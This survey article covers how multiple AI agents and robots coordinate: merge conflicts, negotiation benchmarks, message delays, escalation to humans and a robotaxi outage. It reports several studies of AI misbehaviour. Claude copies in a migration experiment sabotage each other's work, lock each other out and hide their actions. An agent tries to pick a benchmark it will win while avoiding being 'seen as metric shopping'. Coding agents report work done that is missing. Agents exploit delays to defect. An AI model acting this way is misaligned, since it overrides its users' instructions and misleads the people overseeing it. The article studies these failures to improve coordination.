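Agents spent up to a fifth of their steps communicating. Messages significantly reduced merge conflicts for four of the five models but did not significantly raise success for any of them. An early plan was the best predictor of avoiding a conflict. Conflicts occurred in 29% of runs when the first message contained a plan, compared with 52% otherwise. Agents also mentioned more file paths and line numbers in runs without conflicts.

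Khatua and colleagues explain the lack of improvement by distinguishing where agents edit from what they write. Two agents can agree to edit different lines and still write code that doesn't work together. In one case, the agents kept to separate lines but never discussed the parameter values their code should use.

The researchers then read the logs of 50 failed runs and assigned each a main cause:

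| Cause | Share | What went wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 42% | An agent heard its partner's plan but acted as if that work weren't happening | Both agents described where they would add code for global filters, but one proceeded as if the other's code wouldn't exist |
| Commitment | 32% | An agent didn't do what it had promised | An agent promised a check at lines 100–104 and reported it done, but the merged code didn't contain it |
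| Communication | 26% | Agents didn't exchange the information they needed | One agent asked which approach its partner preferred and got no answer |

These shares come from only 50 runs, so the true share of expectation failures could plausibly be anywhere from about 29% to 56%, and they may not be the most common cause. *CollabSim* (2026) offers some support for ranking them first. It tested agents on four other joint tasks, and in three of them agents agreed least about what their partner intended, though the gaps were small.

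Commitment failures are hard to catch because an agent can't see its partner's copy of the code and has to trust the partner's report that the work is done. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents paste function signatures into their messages, specify exactly where each will insert code, and check that the parts fit before declaring the work finished. Some successful pairs did similar things without instructions, but this was rare.

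### Forming a joint plan and keeping it

Negotiations over shared resources fail in similar ways. *When Plans Collide* describes a game in which two agents draw on a shared pool of resources for their own private projects. It divides joint planning into three stages, each with its own typical failure:

1. The agents learn what they need to know about each other. Here they reveal too little.
2. They form one joint plan. Here they often stick to a first proposal that one of them made before knowing enough, or never progress beyond two separate plans.
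3. They carry out the plan. Here an agent may agree to something and then do something else.

*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) gives figures for what seems to be the same game or a very similar one. In each of four rounds, two agents send up to five messages each and then choose their purchases simultaneously. If together they ask for more of any resource than is available, neither gets anything.

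Suppose two agents share a supply of ten units of wood, and each has a project that needs six units and earns 50 points. They earn nothing if both try to buy six, because that exceeds the supply, or if they split the wood equally, because neither has enough. They do best by taking turns, which earns them a combined 50 points per round. The agents in the experiment often chose equal splits even when an unequal one would have earned more.

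Agents did considerably better in this game when they could exchange messages. When their goals conflicted most, they earned 18% of the best possible joint reward without messages and 63% with them. When their goals were fully compatible, they earned 57% without messages and 87% with them. Yao and colleagues used only scenarios that each model could solve alone with full information, so the remaining shortfall from the best possible reward came from the interaction.

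Messages may have helped more here than in the coding tests because the agents had much less to agree on and could try again. When a purchase failed, both agents could see that their plan hadn't worked, and they earned some reward in 83% of the rounds that followed. Two coding agents, by contrast, may not discover that their work conflicts until both have finished.

Different models sometimes worked together better than copies of one model. With strongly conflicting goals, Claude Sonnet 4.5 paired with GPT-5 mini reached 80% of the best reward, while pairs of the same model reached 64% and 68%. Yao and colleagues suggest that differences in behaviour help when goals conflict, just as such differences help to break ties. The advantage mostly disappeared when the agents' goals were more compatible.

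### Do newer models write better messages?

The two coding studies disagree about the quality of agents' messages. CooperBench (Khatua and colleagues) describes channels full of "vague, ill-timed, and inaccurate messages", while ParallACT (Mediratta and colleagues) found that most conversations were about the right code. ParallACT's message analysis covers only Claude Opus 4.8, which is newer than any model in CooperBench, so better models could explain part of the difference.

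The newer model is only one possible explanation for the different results. CooperBench looked for specific faults, such as repetition, unanswered questions and false claims. ParallACT looked at whether a conversation addressed the shared code and reached an agreement. A repetitive conversation could still do both. The tasks, prompts and software also differed. To tell how much the newer model matters, someone would have to test old and new models on the same tasks and judge their messages in the same way.

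In both studies, agents made concrete agreements that did not hold when their work was merged. Faster delivery alone is unlikely to fix this, because CooperBench's agents received each message at their next step and still did no better than agents without messages. Ren and colleagues found that delivering messages at the next step helped, but their agents were answering questions about code and could not change it.

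### Who acts, on what, in which order

For a conversation to prevent a clash, it has to settle who will change the contested code, exactly what they will change, and in which order the agents will work. In the example about variable names, the agents could agree on the following:

- Agent B will edit the function, and agent A will leave it alone.
- A will send B its stricter rules, and B will apply them to ordinary names and to each part of a dotted name.
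- B will wait for the rules before its first edit. When B has finished, A will check the result against its own task.

Naming B as the owner keeps the agents from writing two versions of the same function. Spelling out the rules keeps them from producing code that merges without conflicts but satisfies only one task. CooperBench's agents had this problem when they agreed on which lines each would edit but not on the design. The order of the steps ensures that B reads A's message in time to use it. A's final check catches any failure to do what was agreed.

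Software can enforce parts of this agreement. It can stop B from editing until B has read the message, and it can reject A's changes to the function, much as AgentRoom rejects competing claims. It can also run both agents' tests before accepting the merge. The agents still have to work out the rules for a function that satisfies both tasks.

Giving each contested function one owner also scales more easily than having one agent do everything, because different agents can own different functions and work in parallel. But if many agents need changes to the same function, its owner becomes a bottleneck.

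## Settling a clash after it has happened

If two agents never named an owner, or didn't keep to their agreement, they may finish conflicting work. CoAgent can undo and reapply writes in a fixed order, but only because it tracks every change from the start. Without such tracking, somebody has to merge the results, an arbiter has to choose between them, or the agents have to settle the conflict themselves.

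### How a clean merge can break a program

Git merges two edited versions of a text by comparing each with the last version they had in common. If only one agent changed a passage, Git keeps that change. If both changed the same lines in different ways, Git reports a conflict and leaves both versions in the file for someone to resolve.

A merge without conflicts can still produce a broken program, as it did in Muku's invoice example. The code below is based on an example by Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*. Agent A speeds up price lookups by keeping copies of prices in a cache, while agent B adds a function that changes many prices at once:

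```
# Agent A's version
def get_price(item):
    if item not in cache:
        cache[item] = prices[item]
    return cache[item]

def set_price(item, price):
    prices[item] = price
    cache.pop(item, None)       # remove the old copy

# Agent B's addition
def set_many(new_prices):
    prices.update(new_prices)
```

The agents changed different lines, so Git combines their work without complaint. But suppose tea costs 100 and somebody lowers the price to 80:

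```
get_price("tea")          # 100, and the cache keeps a copy
set_many({"tea": 80})     # changes the price but not the copy
get_price("tea")          # still 100
```

A's code works only if every function that changes a price also removes the old copy from the cache. B didn't know this because B's version of the project had no cache. Even running both agents' tests on the merged code might not reveal the error, because A's tests don't use `set_many` and B's tests catch it only if they look up the same price before and after changing it.

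Git can also report a conflict between agents that edited different files. Suppose agent A starts a branch on Monday and edits `x.py`. Somebody else changes the same lines of that file on Tuesday, and agent B starts a branch from the updated project on Wednesday and edits only `y.py`. Merging the two agents' branches causes a conflict in `x.py` because B's branch contains Tuesday's change.

In *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents*, Subramanian, Xu and Karthik (2026) found no shared files in 79 of 167 conflicts between agents' pull requests. They could rebuild both changes from a common starting point in 48 of the 79, and all 48 then merged cleanly. Their sample deliberately overrepresented pairs from different coding agents, so 79 in 167 isn't an estimate of the general rate. Still, updating an old branch before merging is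 an easy precaution.

### What a merge by meaning has to check

A merge by meaning would have to preserve what each change was supposed to do, which no program can guarantee in general. Schesch and Ernst (2026) point out in *Merge-Bench* that no method can even decide, for every pair of programs, whether the two behave identically. In practice, developers rely on narrower checks.

Subramanian and colleagues rank these checks from weakest to strongest: whether the text merges, whether the program builds, whether it passes its tests, and whether it meets a precise specification. They tested only the first check. The table applies all four to the price example and to the earlier clash in which an agent called a function that another had renamed.

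| Check | Renamed function | Outdated price |
|---|---|---|
| The text merges | Passes | Passes |
| The program builds | Fails in most compiled languages | Passes |
| Both agents' tests pass | Fails if a test runs the call | May pass |
| The price returned is always the current one | Does not apply | Fails |

The last check requires somebody to have written the rule down. The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proposes that agents declare their assumptions as well as what they read and write. Agent A would declare that every price change must clear the cache. Merging software could then search the combined code for anything else that changes prices, and would find `set_many`. This helps only if A recognises its assumption.

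Tests are easier to obtain, but developers have to compare the results carefully. Xia and colleagues run the same tests on each agent's change alone and on the two changes combined. They count a failure in the combined version as a clash only if the test passes with each change alone. At first, they ran each agent's change only against that agent's own tests, so a change that broke the other agent's test by itself looked like a clash after the merge.

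With the corrected method, Xia and colleagues found a clash in only one of 834 runs based on 417 pairs of past changes to Django, a Python web framework. When they made a breaking change to a function that the agent's task had to use, 105 of 108 runs failed. Neither figure shows how often agents clash in ordinary work, because the researchers designed the tasks in the second test to clash, and the past changes in the first had already been reviewed. They had also excluded pairs of past changes whose original versions didn't merge cleanly.

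That test is better evidence about repair. Describing the other change to the agent after that change was finished fixed 89 of the 108 runs, so the agents could usually adapt when they knew what had changed. Some of the remaining runs failed because the agent edited the altered function itself and caused a textual conflict.

### Letting a language model merge

A language model can also rewrite conflicting passages. Shen (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?*, tested this on 49 conflicts in which the two sides had made incompatible changes. GPT-5.4 matched the developer's solution in 55% of cases and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 59%. AutoMerge, the best of five older tools, scored lower, at 37%, mainly because it often left the conflict unresolved. When it did produce a merge, it matched the developer's solution 47% of the time, and another older tool matched it in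 55% of the merges it produced.

Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged whether each merge matched. In a trial against human ratings, it never accepted a bad merge but rejected about a third of the good ones, so Shen treats the scores as lower bounds. In the main test, however, it accepted four of the five merges that failed a basic check for valid Java, so some scores may be slightly too high. An ordinary program should check each merge before a model judges it.

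A wrong merge can be worse than an unresolved conflict because nobody knows to look for it. Schesch and Ernst tested 2025 models on 7,938 conflicts in 11 programming languages. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the developer's code in 52.6% of cases, wrote different code in 42.1% and left the rest unresolved. Grok 4 matched the developer's code in only 31.7% of cases, but wrote different code in just 20.9%.

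If a correct merge saves ten minutes and a wrong one wastes ten, the two models would save almost the same time over 100 conflicts, about 105 minutes for Gemini and 108 for Grok. If a wrong merge wastes 20 minutes instead, Gemini would lose 316 minutes and Grok 101, so leaving every conflict to a person would be better than using either. This counts all code that differs from the developer's as wrong, although some of it may work equally well. The figures still show why a merging agent needs the option to leave a conflict alone.

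Merging with a model can also be unpredictable. *S-Bus* had GPT-4o-mini merge the same 45 pairs of conflicting text edits twice, and in two thirds of cases the two results had less than 60% of their distinct words in common. Merging was also slower, taking a median of 4.4 seconds, compared with 2.4 seconds for rejecting one edit and having the agent try again. Mediratta and colleagues found that a better merge often comes too late when the agents' changes have already diverged in design.

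### MPAC's path from a conflict to a decision

Some conflicts need a decision about whose plan takes priority. This is harder when agents work for different people, because no agent has authority over the others. The Multi-Principal Agent Coordination Protocol (MPAC), which Qian, Fang and Li (2026), in *MPAC*, designed for this situation, specifies how agents get a decision:

1. Each agent declares what it intends to do and which files or other resources it will touch.
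2. A central program, the coordinator, compares these declarations. If two overlap, it sends a conflict report that gives the agents involved, the type of conflict and its severity.
3. Each agent accepts or disputes the report, or only confirms that it has seen it, and can explain its position.
4. An agent with the right role issues a resolution, or somebody escalates the conflict to an arbiter, who can be a person. The coordinator rejects resolutions from anyone without the authority to make them.
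5. If no resolution arrives in time, the coordinator freezes the contested files and rejects further changes to them.

Ideally, the agents therefore settle the conflict between their plans before either edits anything. MPAC also checks versions when agents save their changes.

Qian and colleagues demonstrated this with two Claude agents working on a small web application. Alice's agent was going to fix a security bug in `auth.py` and `auth_middleware.py`, and Bob's was going to remove duplicated code from the same two files and `models.py`. The coordinator reported the overlap, and each agent gave its position separately. Both put the security fix first. After Alice's agent saved its fix, the first attempt by Bob's agent failed the version check, so it redid its changes on top of the fix and succeeded. In another demonstration, two agents disputed an overlap, and a third Claude agent settled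 it as arbiter.

The demonstrations show that the process works, but they don't measure how often agents would reach a good settlement. Choosing between an urgent security fix and a tidy-up is also easy. Qian and colleagues timed one group of three agents, which reviewed a code change in 27 seconds with MPAC and 132 seconds when working in turn. That was a single run, and much of the gain came from letting the agents work at the same time.

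The coordinator finds overlaps only in the resources that agents declare. If the cache and the bulk price update were in separate files, it wouldn't report a conflict. It is also a single point of failure, because agents must stop changing shared state whenever the coordinator is unavailable.

### Three agents, three languages

In the migration experiment mentioned at the start, Anthropic tested how agents settle a conflict when nobody has given them a procedure. Researchers started three copies of the same Claude model and told each to rewrite the same Python program, on a shared machine, in a different language. The agents didn't know about each other at first. The researchers did 120 four-hour runs for each model. They based the experiment on behaviour they had seen in real use.

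The agents' instructions were incompatible, so no merge could satisfy all three. Every model quickly assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. The agents sabotaged each other's work, protected their own and sometimes disguised what they were doing. Anthropic classified the outcomes as follows:

| Outcome | What happened |
|---|---|
| Force | One agent locked the others out |
| Passivity | All but one agent refused to continue |
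| Truce | All the agents agreed on a way to end the conflict |
| Not settled | The conflict was still going on when time ran out |

Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of runs, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours.

In many of the truces, agents realised that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. They explained this in notes or in the messages attached to their changes, apologised, removed their harmful code and asked a human to intervene.

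The truce rate measures only how runs ended. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked the others out, then reversed this as part of a truce. On a real system, the lockout might have done damage before the truce. Anthropic concludes that a more capable model isn't necessarily more cooperative, since it can also use force more quickly.

With 120 runs per model, the difference between Mythos 5 and the older models is unlikely to be due to chance. But the runs covered only one task, each run used copies of a single model, and the agents had enough access to shut each other out. Limiting that access would prevent some of the worst acts, though the agents could still keep replacing each other's versions of the program.

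### Settling it with a contest

In several runs, Mythos 5 agents proposed a performance contest between the versions written in different languages. This ended the conflict, and the agents could verify the result. But the choice of measure can determine the winner. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, looked for a test that would seem neutral but that Rust would probably win. In its reasoning, it reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping".

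The agents working in Go and TypeScript accepted defeat and abandoned their users' instructions. But speed may not have been their users' priority. Somebody might choose TypeScript because the rest of the team knows it, and be happy with a slower program. A contest is a fair way to settle such a conflict only if the users agree to hold it, choose the measure and accept that they might lose. The agents could still run the tests and give the results to the users as evidence.

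### When to stop and ask a human

Asking a human takes time, so agents shouldn't do it for every conflict. Suppose a wrong settlement would take five hours to repair and the agents have a 10% chance of getting it wrong. The expected loss is 30 minutes, so they should ask only if waiting for an answer would delay the work by less than that. If two versions of a function differ only in formatting, the agents can pick one and run the tests.

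In the migration experiment, the agents had no basis for estimating that chance because they didn't know why each user wanted a particular language or how much it mattered. When instructions can't all be met, agents should therefore ask before dropping any. An agent should also stop when the only way to continue is to cut off another agent's access or disable its work, because neither user is likely to have authorised that.

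Irreversible actions need a human decision too. Fu and colleagues recommend that the software around the model enforce this, even if the model would otherwise proceed. They add that a fixed list of forbidden commands isn't enough, because the same command may be safe on a disposable copy but dangerous on a live system.

The timing of the request also matters. Many agents in the migration experiment asked for help only after they had sabotaged each other. An agent could stop and ask for help the first time it finds that somebody has deliberately undone its work. While it waits, it should leave the contested part alone, as under MPAC's freeze, and continue with unaffected work. A useful request would include each agent's instructions, the changes made so far and the available options, so that the person doesn't have to reconstruct the dispute.

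The person who answers also needs the authority to decide. One user can withdraw their own request but can't overrule another user's. If the users have no common manager and haven't named an arbiter, the agents must ask all of them. Fu and colleagues suggest recording each decision in the agents' permissions and escalation rules, so it also guides later cases.

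## What delay does to each remedy

Warning another agent, negotiating with it and asking a person all take time, and the agents often keep working in the meantime. A warning prevents a clash only if it gets through early enough:

```
detection + delivery + reading < time until the recipient acts
```

Detection delay is the time before a change is noticed, and reading delay includes any wait until the recipient checks its messages. Suppose agent A renames a function that agent B is using. A monitoring program checks for changes once a minute and delivers its warning in one second, but B can't read the warning until its current model call ends, up to 45 seconds later. In the worst case, B reads the new name 106 seconds after the change. If B saves its code after 90 seconds, the warning is too late. A faster network would shorten the delay by at most one second, while reporting the change as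 soon as A saves it would shorten the delay by up to 60 seconds.

Late warnings did little good in NP-Bench when agents edited at the same time, and in ParallACT more than a quarter of messages arrived after the recipient had finished. Delay matters less if the recipient can undo its action. In the server-cluster clash, B copied the faulty image two seconds before A repaired the original. No message about the repair could have prevented the copy, but B could still fix the copy afterwards.

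### The chance that a reading is out of date

Suppose other agents change an item at random moments, independently of one another, at an average rate r. To find the chance that a reading is still current after time L, divide L into n short slices. The chance of a change in any one slice is about rL/n, so the chance of no change in any of them is about (1 − rL/n)ⁿ. As the slices get shorter, this approaches e^(−rL), and therefore:

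```
P(stale after time L) = 1 − e^(−rL)
```

If nine other agents each change the item every 30 minutes on average, r is 9/30, or 0.3 changes per minute. An agent that reads the item and reasons for five minutes has rL = 1.5, so its reading is stale 78% of the time. To keep that risk below 10%, it would have to act within 21 seconds of reading the item.

Notifications help by shortening L. An agent that hears of every change within two seconds can be unaware only of a change made in the last two seconds, and the chance that there was one is 1%. If it checks for messages only every 45 seconds, the chance that it is unaware of a change just before a check is 20%.

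The formula overstates the risk when changes come in bursts. If the nine agents' changes always came in groups of three, there would be only 0.1 groups per minute, and the chance of a stale reading after five minutes would be 39%. But an agent that reads the item during a busy period faces a higher-than-average risk.

### Which remedies depend on timing

Delay slows some remedies and makes others fail. Remedies that only set the order of actions usually keep their guarantees, because an agent that hasn't heard from its predecessor waits. Remedies that rely on timely updates are more likely to fail, because agents keep acting when an update is late.

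| Remedy | What delay does | What still holds |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order of resources | Agents wait longer | No circular wait |
| Right of way with PIBT | Robots moving in step wait for the slowest | The guarantee of progress, if they stay in step |
| Locks | One slow holder delays everyone in the queue | The result matches working in turn, unless a lock expires too early |
| Version checks | More attempts fail | The system rejects writes based on outdated readings |
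| Advance division of work | Tasks wait for the results they need | Scopes stay separate |
| Broadcast | Agents act on old news | Merged copies match once all the updates arrive |
| Negotiation | An agent may act before the reply arrives | Nothing, unless agents wait for a confirmation |
| Repair after a clash | Agents build more work on the conflict | Depends on whether they can undo it |

At the same rate of change, if nobody notices a bad edit for 20 minutes, the nine agents will have changed the item six more times on average. Some of those changes may depend on the error, so a late repair may have to fix them too.

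### Why two agents can't be certain they agree

Negotiation has a further problem if messages can go missing. In the two generals problem, a thought experiment, two armies are on opposite sides of a valley and can defeat the enemy in it only by attacking together. The generals communicate through messengers, whom the enemy may capture. General A proposes an attack at dawn, and General B sends back an acceptance. B doesn't know whether A received the acceptance, and A won't attack without it. A could confirm that it arrived, but then A wouldn't know whether B received the confirmation.

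No finite number of messages solves this. Suppose some exchange guaranteed that the generals either both attack or both hold back, and that they attack if every message arrives. The shortest such exchange must contain at least one message, because the generals couldn't agree on anything without one. The sender of the last message gets no reply, so that general will attack whether or not the message arrives. The other general must therefore attack even without it. A shorter exchange that leaves it out would then also work, which contradicts the assumption that this one was the shortest.

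The generals lack common knowledge of the plan, which would require that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Each message that arrives adds only one more level, so no finite exchange can provide all of them.

Software agents can usually avoid having to act at the same moment. Two agents that share a file, for example, only need to avoid editing it at the same time. If A owns the file, it can stop editing before it sends the message that hands the file to B. If that message is lost, the file sits idle for a while, but the loss can't cause a clash.

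### Acknowledgements, time-outs and leases

An acknowledgement confirms that a message arrived, and the sender can repeat the message until it receives an acknowledgement. If each copy independently has a 10% chance of being lost, the chance of losing all three of three copies is one in a thousand. When only the acknowledgement is lost, the recipient gets the same request twice. Each request needs a unique number so that the recipient can recognise a repeat and avoid, for example, making a payment twice.

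A time-out lets an agent stop waiting for a reply, but the agent still doesn't know whether the other agent has crashed, is in a long model call, or has sent a reply that got lost. The waiting agent may therefore wrongly conclude that nobody is working on a task.

A lease, or expiring lock, can end safely without another message between the agent and the server. Suppose an agent requests a 60-second lease at 12:00:00, the server grants it at 12:00:03, and the reply arrives at 12:00:05. The agent counts from its request and stops at 12:01:00, while the server counts from the grant and gives the resource to nobody else until 12:01:03. The agent therefore has 55 seconds of use. A slower reply would shorten that time but would never let two agents hold the lease at once.

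This works if the two clocks run at nearly the same speed and the surrounding software blocks late writes. A lease long enough for a whole model call avoids the interruption, but agents again have to wait for long-held locks.

### AgentComm-Bench: late, lost and outdated messages

In *AgentComm-Bench*, Bansal and Gangwani (2026) measured how much bad communication harms a group of simulated robots. In their navigation test, a coordinator sends each of four agents three waypoints to visit, one after another, on a 20-by-20 grid. The agents have 50 steps to reach them. The table gives the share of waypoints reached over 30 episodes per condition.

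| Condition | Waypoints reached |
|---|---|
| Perfect communication | 96.7% |
| Messages half a second late | 65.8% |
| Agents up to 10 steps out of step | 52.2% |
| 80% of messages lost | 10.0% |
| 80% lost, each message sent twice | 21.9% |
| Information not refreshed for 20 steps | 2.5% |
| No messages at all | 3.6% |

In this simulation, a half-second delay makes the information 10 to 15 steps old, so an agent may still be heading for its old waypoint after the coordinator has assigned the next one. Outdated information reduced the score to the level seen with no messages. The difference between 2.5% and 3.6% is only four waypoints out of 360 (nine versus 13).

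Sending each message twice helps because the message is lost only if both copies are. If 80% of transmissions are lost independently, both copies are lost 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). The benefit was larger when losses were lower. At 40% loss, agents reached 55.0% of waypoints with single messages and 86.1% with double ones. But real radio links often fail in bursts, and a burst can destroy both copies. When Bansal and Gangwani simulated bursts at an average loss of 40%, sending twice raised the score only from 58.3% to 68.3%.

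Double messages also need twice the bandwidth. With the original bandwidth, each copy had room for only half the map, so agents couldn't receive many of their waypoints and reached 34.2% even without losses. This comparison is unfavourable to double messages because the coordinator sends each waypoint as a list of 400 numbers, one for each cell, although nine bits could identify the cell.

These results come from a toy world in which the agents depended entirely on messages to know where to go. A real robot could do more to cope with lost messages. At 80% loss, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten consecutive messages arrives, so a robot that kept driving to its last known waypoint should rarely be lost for long. The low scores suggest that the simulated agents got little benefit from remembering earlier messages.

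Old information can also be worse than none. In a second test, the agents combined their sightings of objects. Agents that shared nothing scored 95.8 out of 100 for accuracy, but with outdated messages the score fell to 14.0. The software kept every object that any message reported, so it filled the map with objects that were no longer there. Lost messages did no harm in this test. Giving old messages less weight didn't help, because the software ignored the weights when it combined the reports. Bansal and Gangwani recommend that agents stop using shared information when the connection gets bad enough.

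### When delay makes it pay to cheat

The agents in that benchmark all had the same aim, but agents working for different people may be tempted to exploit a delay. *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata, 2026) tested this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

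Two copies of GPT-5-mini or Claude Sonnet 4 chose every second, for 60 seconds, whether to cooperate or defect. Mutual cooperation earned each agent three points and mutual defection one, while an agent that defected against a cooperator got five. A new choice took effect, and became visible to the other agent, only after a fixed delay. The prompt described the delay and gave each agent the goal of maximising its own reward, but didn't suggest exploiting the delay.

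With both models, mutual cooperation was highest with no delay. It fell at delays of 5 and 10 seconds, then partly recovered at 15 and 20. Mutual defection hardly changed, so the variation was mainly in how often one agent exploited the other.

A delay makes defection more profitable because it postpones retaliation. Defecting against a cooperator earns two more points per second than cooperating, so with a five-second delay an agent can gain about ten extra points before retaliation takes effect. In one trial, an agent took the lack of retaliation as a sign that its partner was patient, and defected.

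Nishimoto and colleagues think cooperation recovered at long delays because each exchange of retaliation took longer, so fewer fitted into a game. They reproduced the pattern with a simple program that usually copies its opponent and, when it doesn't, defects more often as the delay grows. This shows that their explanation is possible but doesn't establish that it is correct.

The recovery may also depend on the experiment's time limits. The agents' record of past changes covered 15 seconds, so with a 20-second delay, an agent's own defection had dropped out of the record before the other agent could respond. The first agent couldn't easily connect the response to its defection. Each delay was tested in only ten trials, and both agents had the same personality, described as agreeable, anxious and not very conscientious, so the results are a poor basis for choosing a longer delay. They do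 suggest that a remedy based on punishing uncooperative agents, such as denying them a turn, needs to act quickly.

### Keeping the order instead of the timetable

Robot fleets have a remedy that tolerates delay much better. A path planner gives every robot a timetable, but robots slip, slow down and meet obstacles. *Persistent and Robust Execution of MAPF Schedules in Warehouses* (Hönig, Kiesel et al., 2019) shows how to ignore the planned times and keep only the order in which robots pass through each cell, recorded in an action dependency graph.

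Suppose robots A and B both have to cross cell X, and each move takes one second. In the plan, A enters X in the first second and leaves in the second. B enters in the third and leaves in the fourth. The graph has a point for each move and an arrow to every move that has to wait for it:

```
Robot A:   enter X  →  leave X
                          ↓
Robot B:               enter X  →  leave X
```

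The horizontal arrows keep each robot's own moves in order. The vertical arrow means B may not enter X until A has reported leaving it. Suppose A breaks down in X for ten seconds. If B followed the timetable, it would drive into A. Under the graph, B waits until A has left, enters X in the 13th second and finishes ten seconds late.

As with a wait-for graph, there can be no deadlock if the arrows form no loop. The planner therefore has to avoid the rotations that PIBT relies on, because each robot in a rotation could enter a cell only after the next robot had left it, and these dependencies would form a loop.

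*A Holistic Architecture for Monitoring and Optimization of Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2025) states that execution remains safe however long a robot is delayed, provided the delay is finite. Slow messages are also safe, because a robot reports only after finishing a move and the next robot waits for that report. If a robot never moves again, every robot that has to pass after it will eventually stop, so somebody must remove the stalled robot or make a new plan.

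Making all robots advance in lockstep would also be safe, but slower. If each of 100 robots has a 1% chance of a delay at any step, at least one will hold up the whole fleet in 63% of steps. With the graph, only robots whose next moves depend on the delayed robot have to wait.

Planners can also leave spare time between robots. In *Analyzing Planner Design Trade-Offs for MAPF Under ADG-Based Realistic Execution*, Yan, Li and colleagues found that this made little difference with few robots and did clearly worse as the floor became more crowded. Modelling the robots more accurately worked better. Plans that allowed for turning cut average travel time in simulation by 27% to 33%, and allowing for speed and acceleration cut it by a further 17% to 20%.

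### How much time a delayed robot costs the others

Zahrádka, Woller and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Replan?*, measured how far one disturbance spreads when robots follow such a graph. They ran 12,000 simulated experiments on four maps with 5 to 25 robots. In each experiment, an obstacle blocked one cell on a robot's route for at least three seconds. The robots' combined travel time rose from an average of 348 seconds to 368. In half of the runs the increase was less than 11 seconds, but in the worst 5% it was more than 73.

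Replanning at a random moment hardly helped on average, even though the planner found the best possible plan each time. The new plan was often no better than the old one, and the planner didn't know about the obstacle. Replanning saved time in only about 7% of runs, though it sometimes saved as much as 200 seconds.

Zahrádka and colleagues therefore trained a small neural network to predict when a new plan would help. The best predictors were how late the robots already were and how much extra waiting that lateness would cause. On 3,600 test cases, the network recommended a new plan 301 times and captured 94.6% of the available savings. Those savings were only about 1.4 seconds per case, or roughly 7% of the average time lost to the obstacle. A planner that could detect the obstacle or replan several times might save more.

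Another option is to change the order without changing the routes. If A breaks down before it enters X, B can go first and lose no time. The original graph doesn't allow this. *Receding Horizon Re-ordering of Multi-Agent Execution Schedules* (2023) introduced a version with arrows that can switch direction. Its method repeatedly looks for the deadlock-free order with the shortest total travel time.

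Finding the best order takes too long for large fleets, so later methods settle for a good one. *From Discrete Plans to Real-World Execution* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a neural network to predict how long each move will take, then chooses routes and passing orders accordingly. On physical robots, this reduced total execution time by up to 15.3%, which includes gains from both better routes and reordering.

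The task lists that coding agents share also enforce the order of tasks but not their timing, so a task that hasn't been reported as done holds up the work that follows, just as a stranded robot does.

### Robotaxis waiting for remote help

A warehouse robot can usually wait safely, but a car that waits at a junction blocks the road. Waymo's robotaxis did this in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of the city and many traffic lights went dark. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but in some cases a car requests confirmation from a remote worker that it can go and waits for the answer.

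Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog and slow answers added to the congestion. According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave California's regulator, the cars had no notable trouble in the first hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above the usual number and answers slowed down. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its ride service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back.

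Such a backlog can grow quickly. Waymo hasn't published its request rates, but suppose remote workers can answer 20 requests a minute and 30 arrive. The queue grows by ten a minute, so after half an hour 300 cars are waiting, and a new request waits 15 minutes for an answer. Each car's request is sensible on its own, but a power cut makes many cars send requests at once. Waymo introduced the confirmations early on, when its fleet was smaller, and says they worked in smaller outages.

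Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area, and Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Waymo notes that not all of these were at dark signals, and that some were due to ordinary traffic or other drivers. In more than 96% of all the stops, the car drove on by itself. This is consistent with the count from SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, which reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars. SFCTA also reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires.

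Overloaded helpers may have been only one cause of the delay. *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) reports that the outage also knocked out mobile networks, which would have slowed requests and answers even with enough staff. Waymo's accounts mention only the number of requests.

Some of the cars also blocked each other. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote workers deal with each car separately. A worker might tell one car to go while the car in front of it is still waiting for an answer.

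Waymo says it can now mark an area as having a blackout, so cars there need fewer confirmations, and that a sudden rise in requests about dark signals triggers an alert. These changes reduce the load and warn staff earlier, but cars still need a safe way to wait, such as pulling over before asking, when answers are slow for some other reason.

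## What partial observation does to each remedy

A warehouse robot sees only a few metres of floor, and a coding agent reads only some of a project's files. Fast messages don't help an agent that never sees what it needs or doesn't know whom to ask. Agents may see only part of the environment, they may not know that other agents exist, or the software that coordinates them may have no record of what each has read. A remedy can work despite one of these gaps but fail because of another.

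### The decision problem in symbols

Researchers model a team with partial views as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) defines it by seven parts:

```
⟨I, S, A, T, R, Ω, O⟩
```

- I is the set of agents.
- S is the set of states the environment can be in. For coding agents, a state would include the full contents of the project.
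- A contains the actions open to each agent.
- T gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and everyone's actions.
- R is the reward, which the whole team shares.
- Ω contains the observations each agent can make.
- O gives the probability of each combination of observations.

Each agent follows a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every sequence of observations the agent might make. The problem is to find a set of policies, one per agent, that maximizes the team's expected total reward.

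Suppose robots A and B arrive at opposite ends of a passage that only one can use at a time. Each can go or wait. Each robot's load has a 50% chance of being urgent, and each robot knows only whether its own load is urgent. The team earns two points if a robot with an urgent load goes alone, one point if a robot with an ordinary load goes alone, and nothing if both go or both wait.
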